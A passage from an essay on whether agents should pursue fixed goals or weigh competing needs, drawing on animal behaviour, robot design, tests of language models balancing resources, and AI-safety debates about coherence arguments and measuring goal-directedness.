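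A stronger reason to keep the rewards separate is that priorities can change. Suppose one route brings the robot 8 units of benefit from fuel and 2 from water, and another brings 3 from fuel and 6 from water. With equal weights, the totals are 10 and 9. If water becomes twice as important in hot weather, they become 12 and 15, and the robot should change routes. An agent that had stored only the totals would have to learn this from new experience, while one with separate values could recalculate immediately. It might still have more to learn, because its values describe what happened when it acted on the old priorities. Dulberg and colleagues also note that a combined reward may be undesirable when the importance of each objective is unknown or variable. If the agent can observe what changes its priorities, a single learner can include that in its description of the situation, as Keramati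 and Gutkin's does with hunger. Separate rewards are most useful when nobody foresaw the change.

Safety may be another reason. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, argues that artificial agents should have several independent goals that conflict, as people do. If a designer specifies one of the goals badly, the others limit the damage. He also recommends a form of fatigue that makes an agent more likely to switch goals the longer it has suppressed the others, so that it does not pursue any one goal to excess. He accepts that such an agent would be more easily distracted and perhaps less efficient.

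His paper contains no experiments, and the protection he describes depends on how the agent combines its goals. If the agent adds their values and one faulty goal has values a hundred times too large, that goal will determine almost every choice. A limit on how much any goal can contribute would help, but it would also limit how much a goal could contribute in a real emergency.

### Language models asked to keep a balance

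In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models, which are trained to predict text, can balance several needs. They gave simple control tasks to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each trial lasted 100 steps. At each step, the model read a few numbers describing its situation, chose how much to consume or harvest, and received rewards.

| Task | What it required | What the models did |
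|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Take a steady amount without using up the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Keep one internal level near a target | Consume when low, wait when high | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Do the same for each | Both sometimes drove one level far above its target |
| Collect two resources, each worth less as the total grows | Keep the totals roughly equal | Both often collected only one |

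The failures usually came after a period of reasonable behaviour. In one trial with two internal levels, GPT-4o mini began well but then consumed more and more of one resource. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the corresponding level ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. The other level stayed close to its target throughout.

In a trial of the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into one resource at every step shown. That resource reached 1,076 units while the other stayed at 154. If the reward for another unit is inversely proportional to the amount already collected, another unit of the neglected resource would have earned about seven times as much as another unit of the favored one. Results improved when the instructions included a sentence recommending balance, but the failures still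 occurred.

The task with two internal levels required no trade-off, because the levels were independent and the supplies unlimited. Two simple thermostats, each consuming just enough to make up its own shortfall, would have done well. The models could already do this for one level, including waiting when it was too high, so they apparently understood the basic task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, none of which they tested. The models may have continued the pattern of their own recent answers, or reverted to maximising without limit. Their training may also have combined different objectives in a weighted sum, which often favours doing all of one thing and none of another. If so, training with rewards that diminish as each objective is met might help.

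Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the examples in *BioBlue*'s tables to illustrate failures and do not report overall scores, so the examples do not show how common each failure was. The two models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also does not compare learning from one reward with learning from several, because the models had finished their training before it began. It does show that separate feedback about each need is not enough to make an agent balance them. GPT-4o mini received the figures for both levels at every step, but its choices stopped responding to one.

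## Is weighing everything on one scale itself the pursuit of a goal?

An agent that balances all its needs still seems to pursue a goal. The rat that follows the squared-deficit rule acts to lower its total cost, and a learning agent acts to raise its total reward. A critic could say that each has one large goal, such as "least cost", and pursues it as single-mindedly as the goal-holder pursued the pool. McFarland would then have compared agents that have small goals with agents that have a large one, and his contrast between goals and trade-offs would fail.

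The squared-deficit rule is the hardest case for him. The cost is zero only when the rat has no deficits, and the rat moves towards that point much as a thermostat brings a room to the temperature on its dial. But an observer who knows only the end point can't predict what the rat will do. The earlier rat, which gave its two needs equal weight, scored eating at 12 and drinking at 16, so it drank. A second rat in the same condition that gives hunger twice the weight scores eating at 24, so it eats. Both rats would be best off with no deficits, but they act differently because they exchange food for water at different rates, which the phrase "no deficits" leaves out.

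Many scales have no end point. A forager that maximises its long-run rate of intake never reaches a state where it has finished. A scale also ranks options when all of them are bad. If a rat has to choose between two dangerous ways out of a burrow, the scale ranks them without specifying a state for the rat to reach.

In other cases, the maximising may exist only in an observer's description. The farm robot that steered by two radio beacons never calculated a total, but an observer could probably find a cost function that fitted its journeys. The same was true of McFarland's automaton model.

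The standard can also come from the designer or natural selection rather than from the agent. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, calls an animal's choice of actions efficient if it achieves a lot of the organism's goals while giving up little, but adds that the animal generally doesn't represent those goals. In one of the contexts that Okasha distinguishes, biologists use this kind of standard when they treat a whole organism as a rational agent. This standard can differ from the agent's own. For example, a rat will work for a calorie-free sweetener, which scores well by the rat's own values but does nothing for its fitness.

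These replies preserve McFarland's distinction but narrow his criticism. Pursuing a goal that included every relevant cost could not make an agent ignore anything that mattered. His criticism applies to goals narrower than the agent's interests, such as "at the pool" or "full tank". Whether anyone also calls the all-inclusive standard a goal makes little difference to how an engineer should build the robot.

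### A utility function for any behaviour

Another weakness of the one-large-goal objection is that everything maximises something. Suppose the farm robot has a faulty wheel and turns on the spot all day. Economists call a rule that assigns a number to each outcome a *utility function*. One such function assigns 1 to any day on which the robot only turns on the spot, and 0 to every other day. The robot gets the highest possible score, so it maximises this function.

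The method works for any behaviour. Given the rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, the utility function assigns 1 to a history in which the agent always followed the rule and 0 to any other history. Following the rule then gets the highest possible score. The goal-holder that walks into danger and the reweigher that stays at home both maximise functions of this kind. Maximising a utility function is therefore not enough for having a goal, or a marble in a bowl would have one. The description is also useless for prediction, because an observer has to know what the agent does before writing the function down.

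In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses this point against a common argument about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments*, he explains, hold that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a strategy it could improve on, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. Some writers had concluded that a very capable AI would avoid such strategies and would therefore pursue goals. Shah objects that maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals. If every possible behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, then requiring an agent to maximise one rules out nothing, not even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

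An overview by the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that any observed history is consistent with coherence, since the agent could value that history above all others. A more detailed blog post on the dispute, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), also finds Shah broadly correct but says the issue is more complex than he suggests. Its author later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relies on.

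If a utility function can depend on the whole history, even behavior that suggests circular preferences can count as maximizing utility. A rat that seems irrational because it runs from food to water to burrow and back to food, using energy and gaining nothing, may place the highest value on a life spent running in circles.

Critics of Shah mostly accept his logic but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One possible connection lies in what the utility function may depend on. Suppose it can depend only on the rat's final condition, and more energy is always better. The circling rat then does worse than if it had stayed still, whatever the other details of the function. Coherence now rules out some behaviour, but only because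 of the added assumption that the agent cares about results and not about how it reaches them.

That assumption needs support, and natural selection provides some for animals. Rats that wasted energy by choosing in circles would have left fewer offspring. Training that rewards results might have a similar effect on an AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. For instance, an animal that preferred some outcomes to others but sometimes chose in circles would be worse off for it, and learning or selection that removed the circular choices would leave an animal that brought about its preferred outcomes more reliably.

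Grace uses the word much more broadly than the strict sense allows. The agent reweighing water against danger at the pool fits her sense, because it consistently does what makes a good balance of the two more likely. Even if she is right about the pressure, it would favour agents that rank outcomes consistently, which doesn't show that they are guided by a description of a state to be reached, so McFarland could accept her claim.

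### What preferences are for

Spurrett argues that many animals have *preferences*, by which he means internal states that represent how much an action, a situation or a combination of the two is worth. An animal with such states does more than behave as if it were weighing values. The states need not be conscious, and the animal need not be able to reason about them.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and received juice or water as a reward. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in the brain's map of eye movements varied with the reward they could expect from each target. Later work found that some of the neurons involved reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks. This correlation does not prove that the activity determines the choice, but the activity plausibly influences it because it occurs in the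 circuits that produce the eye movement.

Spurrett's explanation of why preferences evolved begins with the difficulty of choosing between actions whose drawbacks and benefits differ in kind. He adds that the body makes the choice harder, since even reaching for something on a high shelf commits many muscles that could have done something else. A state that attaches a value to each available action lets the animal pick the better ones more often. The value has to be more abstract than an amount of food or water, because what the animal is shortest of keeps changing. Citing McFarland and Bösser, Spurrett gives the example of grocery shoppers, who are more likely to be short of time than money unless they are poor.

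The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that most animals need to weigh everything on one scale. Signals from inside the body are usually reliable, because organs don't benefit from misleading the animal they belong to, so he thinks a fairly fixed ranking of drives can be enough. Spurrett replies that reliable signals can still be hard to interpret. Skin on the human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine the signals from these areas before it can tell whether the body needs warming.

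Spurrett also objects that an animal with a fixed ranking passes up worthwhile exchanges, though the success of Bryson's Edmund suggests that this may matter little in practice. Spurrett can accept that many animals switch between a few modes, such as foraging and defending a territory, since preferences would still be useful within a mode. Herring gulls, for example, choose which eggs to brood by size, shape, position and colouring. The animal also has to decide when to change mode, and that decision involves benefits and drawbacks too.

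He argues that preferences are useful only for parts of the body that have more than one use, and only where simple cues do not already indicate the right action. A car's airbag has one use and one trigger, so ranking options would not help it. Selection will favour preferences only if their benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run them, and only if evolution can reach such a design from what the animal already has. His argument does not require the animal to learn, because selection could set the values. But an animal that learns from rewards must have something like preferences, since it has to compare what it expected with what it got. By this test, bees, crabs and octopuses probably have them.

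Preferences are not goals in the strict sense. The table compares three ways to control the farm robot when a tractor appears on its route to the pump.

| Control | What the robot stores | Effect of the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| By a represented goal | The pump's position | None, unless something makes the robot reconsider its goal |
| By represented preferences | A current value for each available action | Driving to the pump loses value, and another action may replace it |
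| By neither | Links from particular signals to particular movements | The robot responds only if tractors have a link of their own |

The last kind of control includes the sea slug whose hormone stops it from eating while it lays eggs. An agent can also combine the methods. The goal-chooser used values to select a destination and then used that destination to guide its actions, and rats in the devaluation experiments seem to represent both an outcome and its value.

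Spurrett's account supports McFarland's view that a good design compares costs and benefits, and can do so without specifying an end state. But it weakens the suggestion that an explicit measure of value is unnecessary, at least for animals with many possible actions in a complicated world.

### Why no animal has a complete set

If we ignore its conditions, the argument predicts that animals will put a consistent value on everything they can do. No animal does, and Spurrett gives several reasons why.

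Nerves have limited capacity, so they tend to signal how far something differs from a recent baseline rather than its absolute size. Values are probably compressed in the same way. Suppose a brain represents each option as a share of the total value on offer. If eating is worth 8 and drinking is worth 4, their shares are 0.67 and 0.33. Adding a third option worth 4 lowers those shares to 0.50 and 0.25. The smaller gap makes random noise in the signals more likely to reverse the choice between eating and drinking, even though nothing about food or water has changed. If the brain compresses delays in a similar way, this could also explain why a person prefers the home-made lasagne at noon and the takeaway at five o'clock.

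Comparing every option with every other would also take too long. An animal may choose between foraging and resting before it considers any particular food, or flee when danger passes a threshold and keep fleeing until it detects safety. A newborn that has to feed at once would gain nothing from considering alternatives, so a reflex may take over. An animal may therefore make some choices more finely than others. An omnivore, for example, might have finely graded preferences among foods but a crude rule for when to stop eating.

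Brains also seem to evaluate options in many places at once. Attention, for instance, would be slow if it relied on a central register of values, so it may use a simplified local copy. Such copies can differ, as in Spurrett's example of the abstaining addict whose attention still turns towards signs of the drug.

If he is right, no single quantity inside a real animal governs all its choices, which is another reason "one large goal" describes it poorly. The animal has several partial scales, joined by thresholds and reflexes, and only selection's standard covers them all.

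### Goals with interests of their own

Some psychologists think that people act mainly on goals rather than on a scale of values. In *The Selfish Goal*, Huang and Bargh (2014) propose that goals are psychological processes that drive a person's behaviour, sometimes in contradictory directions and sometimes without the person's awareness. They compare these goals with Richard Dawkins's "selfish" genes, which can spread at the expense of the organism that carries them. Once active, a goal directs the person's attention and actions towards its end state, even if this conflicts with the person's wider interests. A man might become so intent on winning an argument that he insults a friend he wants to keep.

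If Huang and Bargh's theory of human behaviour is right, a represented goal does tend to shut out other considerations, as McFarland's argument requires.

In *Cui bono?* (2013), a commentary on Huang and Bargh's proposal, Spurrett asks what a selfish goal stands to gain. Genes gain copies of themselves, so biologists can calculate what serves a gene's interest. Huang and Bargh hold that a goal succeeds when a person pursues or completes it, but they don't explain why that should count as a reward for the goal. If the reward is the person's satisfaction, the goal is just one of the person's preferences and isn't selfish.

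He also asks how such a goal could gain control of someone's behaviour. A person has only one body and has to choose between options that mix money, food, status, effort, delay and pain. Spurrett cites a review of experiments in which activity in one brain region tracked how desirable people found options of many of these kinds. He argues that if selfish goals affect behaviour at all, they have to compete on the same terms as everything else that motivates the person. Ainslie (2014) makes the same argument in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*. Spurrett adds that inner conflict doesn't require selfish goals, since someone can want both to rest and to work but be unable to do both.

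His question about what goals gain is mainly a problem for the metaphor. A goal could narrow a person's attention without gaining anything, and in Holton and colleagues' experiment people did attend less to the alternatives as they progressed. His question about control is more serious, since something has to determine which goal becomes active and what can interrupt it. But a common currency is only one possible answer. Goals might inhibit one another directly, as egg-laying inhibits feeding in the sea slug, and Spurrett's own account allows for this kind of control.

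### When two costs have no exchange rate

All this assumes that enough of one benefit can make up for a loss of another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* denied that a single value covers every choice, and Spurrett's patchwork suggests that real animals may lack a scale for some comparisons. The dispute about scalar rewards was mostly about how to combine separate scores, but in these cases there may be no correct way to combine them.

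Suppose the farm robot can go to the pump, where it would get 6 units of fuel and 1 of water, or to the tap, where it would get 2 units of fuel and 4 of water. If a unit of water is worth *w* units of fuel, the pump is worth 6 + *w* and the tap is worth 2 + 4*w*. These are equal when *w* is 4/3, so the robot should go to the tap if *w* is higher and to the pump if it is lower. Without any value for *w*, the robot has no reason to prefer either.

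The robot can still rule out some options. If the barn offers 1 unit of fuel and 3 of water, the tap provides more of both, so the robot should never choose the barn when the tap is available. The tap *dominates* the barn. Without exchange rates, the robot can reject an option only when another option dominates it.

Dominance becomes less useful as needs multiply. If two options differ at random on each need, the chance that one of them is better on every need is 1 in 2 with two needs, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. An agent with as many needs as Tyrrell's simulated animal would hardly ever find one option better on all of them. But a rough exchange rate helps a great deal. A robot can already choose the tap if its only information is that water is worth between 2 and 5 times as much as fuel.

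When there is no exchange rate between fuel and water, continual reweighing can do harm. The robot sets off for the pump, then changes its mind and heads for the tap, which is permissible because neither dominates the other. It then switches to a second pump that offers 5 units of fuel and 1 of water, which is also permissible because the tap offers more water but less fuel. The robot ends up with one unit of fuel less than the first pump offered, and no more water. It could avoid this by remembering the options it had turned down or by keeping to its first choice. Commitment is therefore useful for a reason other than Bratman's, which was that deliberation takes time.

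McFarland could answer that natural selection makes fitness the exchange rate for an animal, even if the animal has none of its own. That answer doesn't work for every agent. A robot's owner may have no settled view about how much risk to passers-by is acceptable for a faster patrol, and no process like selection settles it for them.

### Measuring goal-directedness

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, a useful test has to measure how well a particular function predicts what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, partly because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals. They start from the view of Daniel Dennett, who took part in the Oxford debate, that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour.

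In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a passage with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three stages:

1. For each level of success at getting cheese, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming that only a perfect agent has a goal.
2. Choose the level that best predicts the mouse. Here it is 80 per cent. A prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50.
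3. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln 0.5, or −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour would be just as unlikely to be an accident.

Applying the measure to the pool makes the one-large-goal objection precise. Suppose the thirsty animal makes a single choice between going to the pool and staying, and a predator is present on half the trips. As before, going is worth 4 without the predator and −2 with it, and staying is worth 0. The goal-holder always goes, and the reweigher goes only when there is no predator.

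| Agent | Goal-directedness towards being at the pool | Goal-directedness towards the best balance of water and danger |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-holder | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Reweigher | 0 | 0.69 |

Each agent gets the highest possible score on its own standard, so in this behavioural sense, weighing everything on one scale is the pursuit of a goal. But the scores would be the same whether the reweigher represented the balance explicitly or followed the reflex "stay if you see a predator". The measure therefore shows how well an observer can describe an agent as aiming at something, but not what the agent represents internally.

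The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if it can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. This is the same problem as with the turning robot. They avoid it by considering only results separate from the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

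They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Recording which of five actions a robot performed at each of 100 steps takes about 232 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying a destination among the 625 squares of Tyrrell's grid takes about 9. If both accounts fit the robot's movements, the destination is a much better explanation. The penalty helps less with simple reflexes, because "it values turning towards the light" is hardly longer than "it turns towards the light".

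In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal at the edge of a grid while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured how goal-directed the best behaviour was for each size. Goal-directedness towards the whole region fell as the region grew, because doing well became weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, since the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. So an agent built to reach a broad goal can look as if it has a narrower one.

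In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only relief from hunger, and each description can be made more specific without limit. If there is a second mouse, and each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that a score measures how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

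Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to predict from a network's internal connections which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to suggest that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because each network might have encoded its task in its own way, and a program looking for a pattern common to all of them would miss it.

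Their point about specificity is stronger, but experimenters can often decide between the alternatives that matter in a given case. Adams and Dickinson's devaluation test, for example, distinguished pressing a lever for one particular food from pressing it for food in general. Such a test shows whether information about one outcome affects what the animal does, as the strict sense of "goal-directed" requires, without producing a universal score.

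Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings from mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task. They infer that a mouse can reach a goal by representing how far along it is in a familiar sequence, without explicitly representing the goal. Such a mouse would not be guided by a stored end state or by a value for each action, so searching its brain for either could miss what guides it.
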